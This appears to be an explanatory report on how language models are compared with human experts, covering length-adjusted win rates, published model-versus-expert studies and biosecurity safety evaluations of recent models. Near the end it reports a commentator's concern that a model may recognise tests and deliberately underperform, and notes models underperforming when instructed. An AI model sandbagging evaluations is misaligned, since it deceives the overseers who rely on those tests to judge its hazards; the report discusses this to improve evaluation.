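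The lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues seemed to do worse with rubrics than with direct choices. They favoured the document meant to be better in 54% of comparisons when they scored with rubrics and in 67% when they chose directly, which also took less than half as long. But in 99.3% of the directly compared pairs, the document meant to be better was also the longer one, so always picking the longer document would have beaten both methods. The lawyers may therefore have done better with direct choices partly because length swayed them more.

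### Adjusting the win rate

Statistical adjustment leaves both the answers and the grading unchanged. The evaluator records how the two answers in each pair differ in length and formatting, then estimates how strongly those differences predict the winner:

logit P(win) = β0 + β1 × (length difference) + β2 × (formatting difference)

P(win) is the probability that the model wins. The logit, or log-odds, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of P(win) to the probability of losing. It is 0 at a 50% win rate and positive above that. Each difference is the model's value minus the expert's, for example in words or number of headings. β1 and β2 are the amounts that each unit of difference adds to the log-odds. β0 is the log-odds when the two answers match in length and formatting, so converting it to a probability gives the adjusted win rate.

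Suppose that a model wins 70% of its comparisons with plant biologists, and that its protocols are on average 600 words longer. Both sides use plain text, so the formatting difference is zero. The analysis finds that each extra 100 words adds 0.1 to the log-odds, so the average length advantage contributes 0.6. The adjusted win rate follows in three steps:

1. The raw log-odds are ln(0.70 / 0.30), or about 0.85.
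2. Subtracting the contribution of length leaves 0.85 − 0.60, or 0.25.
3. The adjusted win rate is exp(0.25) / (1 + exp(0.25)), or about 56%.

The calculation uses the average length difference for every pair, which is a reasonable approximation unless the differences vary widely. A contribution of 0.6 is also realistic, since the length effect in the lawyers' experiment was about 0.56 on the same scale.

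The adjusted win rate is less certain than the raw one because β1 is itself an estimate. If the data are compatible with values of β1 from 0.04 to 0.16 per 100 words, the adjusted win rate could be anywhere from about 65% down to 47%. Estimating β1 also requires pairs with different length gaps. If the model's protocol is always exactly 600 words longer, no analysis can separate the effect of those words from the effect of the model's knowledge. Graders can also differ in how much they favor length, so *Skewed Score* (2025) proposes a version of this regression that estimates a separate length preference for each grader.

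A more basic problem is that length may reflect quality. Some biologists will have written short protocols because they ran out of time or did not know the later steps. Those protocols lose because they are incomplete, but the regression attributes the losses to length. The adjustment then gives the biologists credit for steps they never wrote.

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzes about 137,000 votes from a French government website where the public compares two anonymous models. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. The results also depended on which features the analysis included. A typical difference in the use of bold type was associated with about 20% higher odds of winning when the analysis covered only formatting, but 11% when it also covered length and language.

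Zilinskas and colleagues then tested whether adjusting for formatting made the ranking a better guide to ability. The adjusted ranking agreed slightly less well than the raw one with each of the seven outside benchmarks they checked, although each difference could be due to chance. The adjustment may have removed a bias, or it may have penalised stronger models for organising their answers well. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that only an experiment that changes the presentation while keeping the content fixed could settle the question.

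### When detail and clarity deserve to win

All these remedies face the objection that clear, detailed writing helps the reader. Someone who has never transformed a chloroplast needs to know how to sterilise a leaf, so a protocol that explains this is more useful to them than one that leaves it out, even if the expert who left it out knew how to do it. Removing the model's advantage in detail would therefore understate how much its answer helps.

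Some evidence suggests that specialists value depth rather than length alone. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 votes from clinicians who asked their own questions and compared two models' answers. The preferred answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804. But length did not reliably predict the winner once the analysis also accounted for formatting, citations and the models' overall strength. The adjusted ratings had a correlation of 0.96 with the raw ones. Of the 153 explanations clinicians gave for their choices, about a third mentioned depth and detail, and about a fifth mentioned accuracy.

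The objection is strongest when the details are correct and the reader needs them. An experienced plant biologist may find the sterilisation instructions tedious, and someone who trusts a wrong detail can waste weeks of work. An evaluator can learn which details help by asking graders to judge each protocol for a specified kind of reader and mark anything that reader would not need.

The raw win rate measures how often specialists prefer the model's answer when both answers are left as written, which is what a laboratory needs to know when deciding where to get its protocols. The adjusted rate estimates how often they would still prefer it if both answers had the same length and formatting. This comes closer to measuring who knows more, but only to the extent that the extra length contains no extra knowledge.

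Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing raw and adjusted rankings side by side, which is also good advice for comparisons with experts. In the petunia example, the model leads at both the raw rate of 70% and the adjusted rate of 56%, so its lead does not depend entirely on length, although the adjustment is uncertain enough that a tie is possible. If the adjusted rate were clearly below 50%, the evaluator would have good reason to pay the biologists to write fuller answers.

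## What have comparisons in biology and other sciences found?

Published comparisons of models and experts rarely involve laboratory protocols. Most use explanations for lay readers, literature reviews or gene summaries, and the human answers range from forum posts to work that took a professional most of a day. Models usually beat forum posts but had mixed results against paid specialists. One model lost to specialists at first but won once it could search the literature.

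### Answers from forums and Wikipedia

Two of the older studies compared models with internet volunteers. In 2023 Xu and colleagues took questions and popular human answers from two Reddit forums, one for simple explanations and one for history. They chose questions posted after GPT-3's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the answers. The judges needed a bachelor's degree in the field and some relevant work experience, and they saw the two answers labelled only A and B.

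GPT-3 won 61.8% of comparisons on average. It won 53.3% in biology, but that figure comes from only 30 judgments, ten by each of three biologists. Even if all 30 were independent, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points. GPT-3 won 65% of comparisons in physics and 50% in chemistry, where there were even fewer judgments.

The biologists also compared pairs of human answers, one with many votes and one with fewer, and chose the more popular answer 76.7% of the time. GPT-3's answers beat the popular ones 53.3% of the time, so under the Bradley–Terry model they should beat the less popular ones about 79% of the time. This estimate is rough because the samples are small and the two sets of questions differ, but GPT-3 could plausibly have tied with biology answers from Reddit or beaten them easily, depending on which posts the researchers picked.

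Winning a comparison also did not always mean that an answer was good. One question was why people go bald on the top of the head but not at the sides. The Reddit answer offered a single theory, about tension in the scalp, while GPT-3 gave a hormonal cause and an environmental one. The expert preferred GPT-3's answer because it was more complete, but noted that both left out genetics.

Sachdeva and colleagues ran a similar study with GPT-4 and 698 newer questions. They took each question's highest-voted Reddit answer if it had at least 50 words. ChatGPT came out during the period they covered, so they ran the human answers through an AI detector, which flagged none of them. The judges were people aged 22 to 32 with a degree in the relevant field.

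These judges preferred GPT-4's answers 80.7% of the time on average, but less often in the sciences, at 75% in biology, 78% in chemistry and 67% in physics. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest that the science questions required more advanced reasoning than GPT-4 could manage. They measured agreement between judges on about 15% of the questions using Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Alpha was 0.36 in biology and 0.01 in physics, so the physics result may reflect the tastes of individual judges more than the quality of the answers.

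In history, the model's share of wins rose from 24.4% in the first study to 91% in the second. GPT-4 was a much better model than GPT-3, but some of the rise probably came from human answers that were easier to beat. The human history answers in the first study averaged 356 words, and many probably came from the history forum. In the second study, Sachdeva and colleagues took all their questions from the forum for simple explanations.

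Wikipedia is a different standard of comparison, because several people may have written and corrected an article. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) compared Wikipedia articles on 240 human genes with articles by WikiCrow, a system built by the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse. WikiCrow searches the scientific literature and writes up the results in Wikipedia's style. The researchers left out genes whose Wikipedia articles were stubs.

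Four contracted researchers checked whether each of 375 statements from the two sets of articles cited a source that supported it. The team shuffled the statements, put all the references into one format and did not tell the researchers where any statement came from. Of the statements the researchers could assess, 83.0% of WikiCrow's and 61.5% of Wikipedia's cited a source that supported them. Another 13.5% of WikiCrow's and 24.9% of Wikipedia's cited a source that did not support them, and the rest had no citation.

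An unsupported statement can still be true. The team inspected the errors and found that 12 of WikiCrow's statements (about 7% of those assessed) and 26 of Wikipedia's (about 15%) contradicted or went beyond their sources. Most of the other errors were misplaced or overly general citations.

Grading single statements probably made the blinding more effective, but it also meant that nobody judged whether a whole article was complete, well organised or useful to a biologist. WikiCrow's articles were better sourced than the ones Wikipedia's volunteers wrote, but the study doesn't show how they would compare with articles by geneticists paid to write them.

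### Answers written by paid specialists

Skarlinski and colleagues did pay biologists in another part of their study, which tested PaperQA2, the literature-search system behind WikiCrow. Nine people who had or were studying for a PhD in biology or a related science answered multiple-choice questions about hard-to-find details in recent papers. They had about a week for each batch of questions, could use any search tool except AI, and earned more if they scored well.

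The biologists, who were well paid and had plenty of time, answered 67.7% of the questions correctly. PaperQA2 answered 66.0% correctly, a difference that chance could easily explain. PaperQA2 declined to answer more often, but 85.2% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 73.8% for the biologists. Multiple-choice questions are very different from gene articles, so the comparison with the WikiCrow result is imperfect. Still, the result suggests that a clear lead over volunteers may not carry over to specialists who have a reason to try hard.

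Asai and colleagues commissioned long-form answers to test OpenScholar, a system that searches 45 million papers and then drafts, criticises and revises an answer. Twelve PhD students and postdoctoral researchers wrote and answered 108 questions about recent literature in computer science, physics and biomedicine (bioimaging and genetics). They spent an average of 56 minutes on each item and could use search engines but not language models.

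Scientists with similar qualifications then compared these answers with those of three systems. Counting ties as half a win, GPT-4o working from memory had a win rate of 39% (31.9% wins and 13.8% ties), and the version of OpenScholar that used GPT-4o had a win rate of 73% (70.0% wins and 6.8% ties). Both used the same model, so the difference came from the literature search and revision steps. A model working from memory is at a severe disadvantage when an answer needs references. In a separate check of GPT-4o's biomedical answers, about 95% of the papers it cited did not exist.

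When describing the comparison's design, Asai and colleagues don't say whether they hid the source of each answer from graders. Even if they did, graders might have guessed it from the length of OpenScholar's answers. The main results also combine the three fields, so they don't show how the system did in biomedicine. The benchmark includes another 1,451 biomedical questions, but the team could not afford to commission expert answers to them.

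Graders rated the human answers differently depending on which system's answers appeared beside them. They called the experts' answers useful about 84% of the time when comparing them with answers GPT-4o wrote from memory, but only about 58% of the time when comparing them with answers from OpenScholar using GPT-4o. (Both figures are calculated from the differences between human and model ratings that Asai and colleagues report.) An answer may seem less useful after the grader has read a fuller one, although differences in who graded which questions could also have contributed. To measure how good the expert baseline is, an evaluator should have some graders read the human answers without the model answers.

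In chemistry, experts did modestly better than a much smaller model. Malikussaid and Nuha (2025), in *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis*, trained an open model with 24 billion parameters to modify molecules and plan how to make them. Five medicinal chemists rated answers by the model and by human experts from 1 to 5, once knowing the sources and once without knowing them.

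| Quality rated | Model, source known | Human, source known | Model, source hidden | Human, source hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific accuracy | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Feasibility of the synthesis | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Creativity | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Reasoning | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Overall usefulness | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.6 |

With the sources hidden, the chemists preferred the human answer 57% of the time. The gap between the model's and the experts' scores widened, although Malikussaid and Nuha conclude that hiding the sources narrowed it. The experts' lead in accuracy grew from 0.2 to 0.4 points, and so did their lead in usefulness. The model also lost its small leads in creativity and reasoning.

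This is the reverse of most of the experiments with true and swapped labels, where people liked a text less if they thought a model had written it. The chemists may have held the model to a lower standard when they knew they were grading a model, or the two rounds may have used different answers. With only five graders, shifts of 0.1 or 0.2 points could also be due to chance. For the same reason, the lack of a significant difference in creativity and reasoning does not show that the model equalled the experts on either.

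The chemists' ratings also do not measure how often the answers would work. In a separate test, 25.6% of the model's synthesis routes were infeasible, for example because they included an implausible reaction or left out a step. The chemists still gave the model 4.1 out of 5 for feasibility. Without a comparable failure rate for the human experts, it is hard to tell whether their higher rating reflects many more workable routes or only a few more.

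### Agreement with experts

Another way to compare a model with specialists is to measure how much their answers overlap. Kokkas, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, did this with 24 research papers relevant to whether a virus resembling one that causes mammary tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in people. Seven specialists in fields such as virology, pathology and oncology filled in a long questionnaire about the papers, with three specialists assigned to each paper. GPT-5, the smaller GPT-5 Nano and two Gemini 2.5 models filled in the same questionnaire, and the specialists did not see the models' answers.

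The long answers included explanations of a paper's relevance, its most important methods and its limitations. GPT-5 scored the overlap between pairs of answers from 0 to 4, without knowing which model it was assessing. No one was asked which answer was better. In the 75 cases where three specialists had answered the same question about the same paper, the models' answers overlapped with individual specialists' answers about as much as the specialists' answers overlapped with each other.

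That result can support a claim that a model answers like an expert, but not that it answers better than one. If a model notices an important flaw that all three specialists missed, its overlap score does not rise, and two answers that share a mistake can score well. The standard is also easy to meet where specialists differ. Their answers overlapped least on questions about methods and limitations, mostly because they picked out different points, so a model needed little overlap to match them there.

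Kokkas and colleagues also checked by hand what the models had left out or added. In 64 to 68 of the 75 cases, depending on the model, the model omitted something the specialists had mentioned. In 51 to 62 cases, it added something that the paper supported but the specialists had not mentioned. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no false additions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash made them in two cases and GPT-5 Nano in seven.

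Most omissions were minor, but those about research methods mattered more. The models often didn't comment on sample size and were less likely than the specialists to mention possible errors in a paper. The overlap scores don't show whether a biologist comparing the two answers side by side would have preferred the model's for its extra detail or the specialist's for its scepticism.

Skarlinski and colleagues got a less favourable result with an older system on a related task, deciding whether published evidence contradicts a biological claim. Experts agreed with each other on about 76% of claims and with the system on about 60%. The team suspected the system was overconfident. Both studies suggest that models summarise what a paper reports more reliably than they judge whether the evidence holds up, and a specialist reviewing a protocol has to do both.

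### A day's work by experienced professionals

The human answers in *GDPval*, the benchmark by Patwardhan and colleagues, took far more work than those in the scientific comparisons. The professionals who wrote them averaged 14 years' experience and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. They based the tasks on work from their own jobs, and a typical task took seven hours. Other professionals from the same occupation graded the unlabelled work.

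In the original results from 2025, the best model won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. In later results, several models won or tied more than 50%, and the best won or tied roughly 74%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that the public leaderboard shows both a win rate and a combined rate for wins and ties. If ties counted as half a win, the best model's score would be somewhat below 74%.

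Presentation also affected which model came first. Claude Opus 4.1 led the original results and did especially well on layout and visual design, while GPT-5 was more accurate and did better on text-only tasks. When the team told GPT-5 to check its work carefully, including the layout, its win rate rose by about five percentage points. Biologists comparing plain-text protocols might therefore have ranked the two models differently.

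The benchmark is only indirect evidence about biology. It excludes physical work and tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, both of which matter in laboratory work. Its instructions also give the model all the context it needs, while a biologist often has to work out what the problem is before solving it. However, the later results show that models can beat experienced people who had much longer than half an hour, at least on clearly specified computer work.

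Some newer research keeps the professionals' work but replaces the human graders with a model. *Joules-to-GDP* used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the judge and showed it the two pieces of work without names and in balanced order. Gemini and two other judge models agreed on 72% to 77% of comparisons, about as often as human graders did in the original study. But judges that share a preference can agree with each other and still differ from specialists. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader that matched human verdicts 66% of the time, and they still recommend human experts. Win rates from model judges are therefore not directly comparable with the earlier ones from human graders.

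### Allowing for the strength of the human answers

The table lists the comparisons in which graders chose between a model's answer and a person's. In the win rates for OpenScholar and GPT-4o, each tie counts as half a win.

| Who wrote the human answers | Model | Share won by the model | Biology alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit users, popular answers (Xu and colleagues) | GPT-3 | 61.8% | 53.3% |
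| Reddit users, highest-voted answers (Sachdeva and colleagues) | GPT-4 | 80.7% | 75% |
| Researchers, about an hour each (Asai and colleagues) | GPT-4o from memory | 39% | Combined with other fields |
| Researchers, about an hour each (Asai and colleagues) | OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 73% | Combined with other fields |
| Chemistry experts (Malikussaid and Nuha) | Small model trained on chemistry | 43% | None |
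| Professionals, about seven hours each (Patwardhan and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6%, including ties | None |

GPT-4 won about four in five comparisons with Reddit users. The newer GPT-4o, working from memory, won only about two in five against researchers on more demanding questions. If GPT-4 and GPT-4o were equally good, the Bradley–Terry model would imply that the researchers' answers beat the Reddit answers about 87% of the time. The true figure could be lower, because the researchers' questions required references, which put GPT-4o at a disadvantage without a search tool.

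OpenScholar has the strongest result for models in the sciences because it compared a model with researchers writing about their own subjects. It shows that by 2024 a model with a good search system could produce literature reviews that researchers usually preferred to reviews that a qualified colleague had spent an hour writing, mainly because the model's covered more material. Graders also complained that some of the papers the model cited were outdated or less relevant than the leading work in the field.

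There is less evidence for biology alone. Models tied with forum users and later beat them, cited sources more accurately than Wikipedia's volunteers, and overlapped with specialists about as much as the specialists did with each other. In these studies, biologists never chose between a model's protocol and one by a specialist who regularly does the procedure. The long-form comparisons with forum users and researchers also didn't compare the model's answer with the best of several human answers to the same question.

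All the models in the table are also old by the standards of late 2026, so their losses are poor evidence about current models, which might well win the same comparisons. Stronger models would probably still win where these models won, but only against human answers of similar quality. An evaluator could learn more by giving a current model the 108 questions from Asai and colleagues. The expert answers have been public since 2024, so the evaluator would first need to check whether the model had seen them in training.

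## How do safety evaluations compare models with biology experts?

Published safety evaluations often score a model's answers and experts' answers separately, then compare the results. Others measure uplift, and in 2026 some developers also relied on small groups of specialists who questioned the model themselves. Any of these methods can lead to the claim that a model has or hasn't reached expert level, but none involves a grader choosing between two texts without knowing their sources.

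### Expert averages at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute has private sets of biology and chemistry questions, both covering experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge. Experts averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, and the best models exceeded the experts' biology average by up to 60%. Each model normally attempts every question ten times. The institute scores models and experts separately, then compares each model's average with the experts'.

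In 2022, models scored about 40% below the biology baseline, or roughly 23%, and one first passed it in early 2024.

The institute's pages appear inconsistent about the biology baseline. The text of its blog post *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the average for biologists with doctorates at 40–50%, but a chart caption in the same post gives 38%. The full report probably explains the difference. It gives "approximately 40-50%" as the range across both tests, and the two averages, 38% and 48%, round to 40% and 50%. The blog post seems to have applied that range to biology alone, so 38% is the figure to use. The choice matters because a score 60% above the baseline is 61% if the baseline is 38%, but 80% if it is 50%.

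A lead expressed this way also depends on how hard experts found the test. The lower their average, the more room a model has to exceed it:

| Test | Experts' average | Lead of a model with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | 163% |
| Chemistry questions | 48% | 108% |
| Biology troubleshooting questions | 44% | 127% |
| Image-based troubleshooting, task with the highest expert score | 64% | 56% |

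Even a perfect model could not be "60% better than experts" on the last of these tasks. On the troubleshooting questions, which ask how to rescue an experiment, the institute reports a lead of almost 90%. This is relative to the biologists' score of 44%, so it means a score of about 83%, or a lead of 39 percentage points. On the full set of biology questions, the lead is about 23 points.

Other models grade the troubleshooting answers, and the institute says it is still working on how to validate such graders. If they give too much credit to answers that spell everything out, their scores will favour models over experts who write briefly.

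The institute also lists protocol writing among the skills at which models outperform people with doctorates. However, its description of the protocol tasks gives a pass mark of 5 out of 10 but no expert score. The details support the narrower claim that models have written feasible protocols since late 2024. The institute has confirmed some of these protocols in a laboratory.

### Protocols that software passed and experts marked down

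The pass mark in the petunia task comes from a rubric with levels from 0 to 10. Pencharz and colleagues explain that a protocol reaches a level only if it meets every requirement for that level and all the levels below, and the grading software stops at the first failure. Identifying the right enzyme and putting the gene in the chloroplast earns at least 1 point. A protocol that scores below 5 lacks something essential and would fail unless someone corrected it, while one that scores 10 is almost certain to work.

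This rule can give very different protocols the same score. If two protocols omit the same early requirement, both might get 2 points, even if one would have earned 8 with that gap filled and the other only 3. The software therefore also gives one to four points of partial credit for each requirement met anywhere in the protocol.

Pencharz and colleagues tested models with a single request, with standard follow-up questions, and with criticism from a second copy of the same model. The models worked from memory, with a web search tool, or with papers that experts had selected. The software graded every protocol ten times and reported the median score. OpenAI's o1-preview had 86% of its protocols passed, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the next best model, had 61%. The selected papers raised Claude's success score by 30% but made little difference to o1-preview's.

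Human experts then checked a small sample of the protocols that the software had passed, and downgraded more than 70% of them. Many protocols mentioned only a generic vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the chloroplast. The rubric required authors to name the specific vector, but the software tended to accept protocols that didn't. The experts kept closely to the rubric rather than applying stricter standards of their own.

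A downgraded protocol might still have passed with a score of 5 or more. But if every downgraded protocol had failed and the sample had been typical of o1-preview's work, that model's pass rate would have fallen from 86% to below 26%. The sample was too small to give a reliable corrected rate, and the models date from 2024. Still, the check is good reason to distrust a pass rate that no specialist has verified.

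It is harder to say whether the requirement was fair. Pencharz and colleagues question whether naming the vector makes success more likely, and how much detail an evaluator could reasonably expect from a human expert given such a general request. A plant biologist might also write "a standard chloroplast vector", assuming any colleague would know which ones are suitable, and she would lose points too. If most experts lost points for the same reason, the models' low scores would mainly reflect a strict rubric. This is one reason the team wants an expert baseline to help calibrate the task's difficulty.

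The software also occasionally gave credit for information that was not in the protocol, and it could not check facts. After several rounds of revision, its scores correlated strongly with experts' scores, but little of that work carried over to new tasks. The pass mark was based on a few experts' judgement.

### Novices with models against experts without them

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (February 2026) combines an uplift study with separate scoring. It compares novices who could use models with novices who had only the internet, then compares both groups' scores with expert baselines.

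Ten participants from fields such as English, philosophy and political science answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people with scientific backgrounds and Python experience did the coding and other long tasks, usually one each. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, corresponding to a rise in accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

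Novices with models beat the experts on three tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, where these novices scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for the experts and 5.1% for novices without models. On a similar test about work with human pathogens, novices with models scored 41.3%, compared with 31.0% for the experts and 10.4% for the other novices. The experts did better on a test of common molecular biology methods, scoring 32.5%, compared with 25.3% for novices with models.

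These results come from few people. Some participants had experience testing models or writing prompts, so they may have used the models better than most beginners would. The experts worked without models, so the results don't show whether novices with models could match experts who also used them.

Models working alone often did better than the novices who consulted them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, almost twice the novices' 25.3%. It also beat the experts, who outscored the novices using models. The novices may have done worse partly because they relied on the models too little. Most novices with access to models tried to verify what the models told them, about half were unsure how to interpret differences between models' answers, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

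One exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard short questions, on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. However, a few participants had found some of these questions online, and the researchers stopped that part of the study early.

When novices used models, their answers were also about 38 words longer on average, contained more step-by-step lists, and were slightly less clear. Most of the tests had fixed answers, so these differences would not have affected the scores. But in an uplift study with written protocols, graders could tell from these differences who had used a model, even if the grading was meant to be blind.

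### Why models did not help with long-form virology

Models did not measurably improve novices' scores on the study's long virology design task. Novices with models averaged 53.4% and those without averaged 58.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers suspect this happened because they gave all participants the published paper describing the underlying method. The internet group did not have to find the paper, so the task mostly tested how well people could interpret it, and a model's ability to find the right source helped little. Scores in the group with models even fell slightly as people kept working.

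The result is also harder to interpret because the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions for human participants, and because some models refused to help. The scores of the models working alone are not a fair comparison either, because those models did not receive the paper and each refusal counted as zero.

In the UK AI Security Institute's uplift study, models did help novices write feasible virology protocols. The two results are compatible if much of the help models give is in finding and choosing the right method. Evaluators who hand out the key paper remove that advantage and make the task less realistic, since someone starting from nothing would have to find the paper first.

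### When models outscore all the experts

After GPT-5.5 outscored the experts on SecureBio's tests, later models widened the gap on the Virology Capabilities Test. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's newest flagship model scored about 61% on this test, compared with about 22% for experts. It scored about the same on a revised version designed to be harder to solve with shortcuts. On the original test, it scored about three points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, but it did worse than earlier models on the molecular biology test and on a test of rare specialist knowledge. All these results come from scoring models and experts separately.

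The rare-knowledge test, World Class Biology, comes closest to a test of long-form answers. Its 96 questions take free-text answers, and its rubrics list what an answer must and must not include. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on it in April and, according to SecureBio, outperformed every expert except one who had answered only two questions. Experts often answered only some of the questions on these tests, so a claim that a model beat every expert can include people who answered very few.

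SecureBio's rankings also depend on how it treats refusals. On the human pathogen test, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% and ranked below Claude Opus 4. But Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions, and SecureBio scored it only on those it answered, which may have been easier than the test as a whole.

Published research can replace a weak human baseline. SecureBio asks models to reproduce AI tools for biology from the papers describing them, then compares the results with the published performance. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards achieved 77.9% to 106.6% of that performance, depending on the task. This method still scores the model and human work separately, but it compares the model with finished research instead of an answer someone gave after half an hour.

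Evaluators can also test models against experimental results. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in November, includes several new biology tests. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes one called Bio-Probe. Seven academics supplied 21 experimental results that they had not yet shared publicly, so the model is unlikely to have seen them in training. The model receives a hypothesis and some background, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis.

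This design avoids disputes over style and who counts as an expert, because predictions are checked against experimental results. But 21 results is a very small sample. If each tested one independent prediction and a model got two-thirds of them right, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points. An evaluator could fairly easily add an expert baseline by asking other biologists in the same fields to make the same predictions.

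Another test in the document simulated several weeks of laboratory work. The model had to alter the DNA of three harmless organisms, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further guidance. OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for a concerning result. Scores from specialists in the same simulation would help it set one.

### Experts who question the model directly

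OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to question a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that had no safeguards and see whether it would produce sensitive ideas about biological threats. The experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge at an early stage of planning. According to Turner, they concluded that the model "shows weakness" at open-ended thinking and struggles to combine known concepts into novel scenarios. OpenAI did not publish the specific findings because they could draw attention to dangerous ideas.

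Panels like this one can ask follow-up questions and explore subjects that no test writer anticipated. They also don't need an answer key, so there is no maximum score for a model to reach. But the exercise uses none of the three designs. The experts knew they were reading a model's ideas, and the published account mentions no human ideas for comparison. Two leading specialists might find almost anyone's suggestions weak. Their verdict would be more informative if they had also judged suggestions from untrained people and other specialists, without knowing who or what had written each one.

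Commissioning and storing human-written ideas about threats would be dangerous, but an evaluator could use harmless ideas instead, such as new ways to protect a crop from disease. Si and colleagues have already shown that judges can compare research proposals from models and specialists written in a common format.

SecureBio used a similar panel for GPT-5.5. Three of its scientists, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, spent about 22 hours talking to the model. One exercise came close to a comparison with expert work. The scientists gave the model a set of samples and a research aim and asked what experiments it would run. Its plan largely matched the unpublished study that researchers had carried out. This result is impressive, but it is a single reported example, and the scientists knew which plan came from the model. The model's refusals also made it hard for two of them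 to explore its knowledge of their specialities.

A panel can also underestimate a model that holds back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, worries that the model may recognise tests and deliberately do worse on them. According to the card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had seen models underperform when told to, but had found no evidence of them doing so spontaneously. Evaluators can encourage human experts with bonuses, but they have no equally simple way to make sure a model is trying.

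OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its High threshold for biology, which is about helping novices. Mowshowitz notes that the model did slightly worse than before on the tests for High and slightly better on the tests for Critical. He doubts it has reached Critical but isn't certain.

### Too few experts and unequal resources

Anthropic also relied heavily on small panels when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026. The company concluded that the model could not replace the scarce specialists described in its higher threshold, mainly because experts who questioned the model found weaknesses in its strategic judgement, ideas and technical guidance. Outside reviewers of the public evidence agreed that the model had probably not crossed the threshold, but they criticised the assessment for relying on possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons.

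A small panel can rule out little. Suppose a proportion p of all suitable experts would find that the model gives serious help. The chance that three randomly chosen experts all find none is (1 − p)³, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 63%. A unanimous panel of three is therefore compatible with more than half of experts disagreeing. With ten experts, the 63% threshold falls to about 26%. Developers usually choose panel members for their skill, which should make each opinion more valuable, but the calculation doesn't account for that. It also assumes that the experts work independently, and a panel whose members discuss their findings may provide even less information.

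The reviewers also objected to the conditions of an automated test in which people and models analysed and designed RNA sequences. People were told to spend no more than two to three hours on it. The model had two hours of tool use, access to a graphics processor and one million tokens. The reviewers estimated that people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. They priced a million tokens at $50 for a model in the same family, and a suitable scientist's time at $150 to $250 an hour. At those rates, two to three hours of work costs $300 to $750, which is 6 to 15 times the price of the tokens. The cost of the processor would narrow that gap, so the reviewers' estimate is only approximate.

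Unlike a short deadline for experts, a small token allowance makes the model look worse, which could hide a dangerous ability. Equal cost is one possible standard, but not always the most relevant one, because a well-funded group could spend far more than $50 on tokens. An evaluator assessing hazard should therefore also increase the allowance until the model's score stops improving.

The reviewers wanted Anthropic to recruit more experts, develop new automated tests and let outside organisations assess the evidence before release. They were also concerned that careful human evaluation would take too long as models improve faster. Evaluators can have little time before a release. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November, and the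 model was released on 17 November.

A source-blind comparison could fit into those three weeks if the expert answers already existed. If five graders each spent an hour on each of 50 pairs of expert and model answers, the grading would take 250 hours, or a working week for six or seven biologists.

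## What does "better than expert" say about hazard?

When a model beats specialists in a blinded comparison, it shows that graders preferred the model's answers. To conclude that the model is dangerous, an evaluator also has to show that people who use those answers are more likely to cause harm. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends reading AI safety evaluations the way scientists read each other's experiments, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims those measurements support.

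### From a preferred text to harm

The argument from a high win rate to a hazard depends on five claims:

| Claim | What would test it | Does a blinded comparison test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Graders prefer the model's text | Source-blind choices by specialists | Yes |
| The text is correct enough to work | A skilled person carrying out the protocol | Partly, if graders also judge whether it would work |
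| A less skilled person can follow it | Beginners using it in a laboratory | No |
| The laboratory work succeeds | A trial with a comparison group | No |
| Harm becomes likelier | An analysis of motives, materials and other obstacles | No |

Plant biologists might prefer a model's petunia protocol to a specialist's without noticing a wrong quantity that would kill the leaf pieces. Even if the protocol is sound, a beginner might not notice a contaminated dish, or might do everything right in a laboratory whose lamps are too weak. The win rate would be the same in all these cases.

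How much a model increases the risk from a dangerous task also depends on what people can find without it. A model that writes better than a specialist adds little if a good published protocol is easy to find, but even a model that writes worse than one could add a lot if the published methods are scattered and hard to follow.

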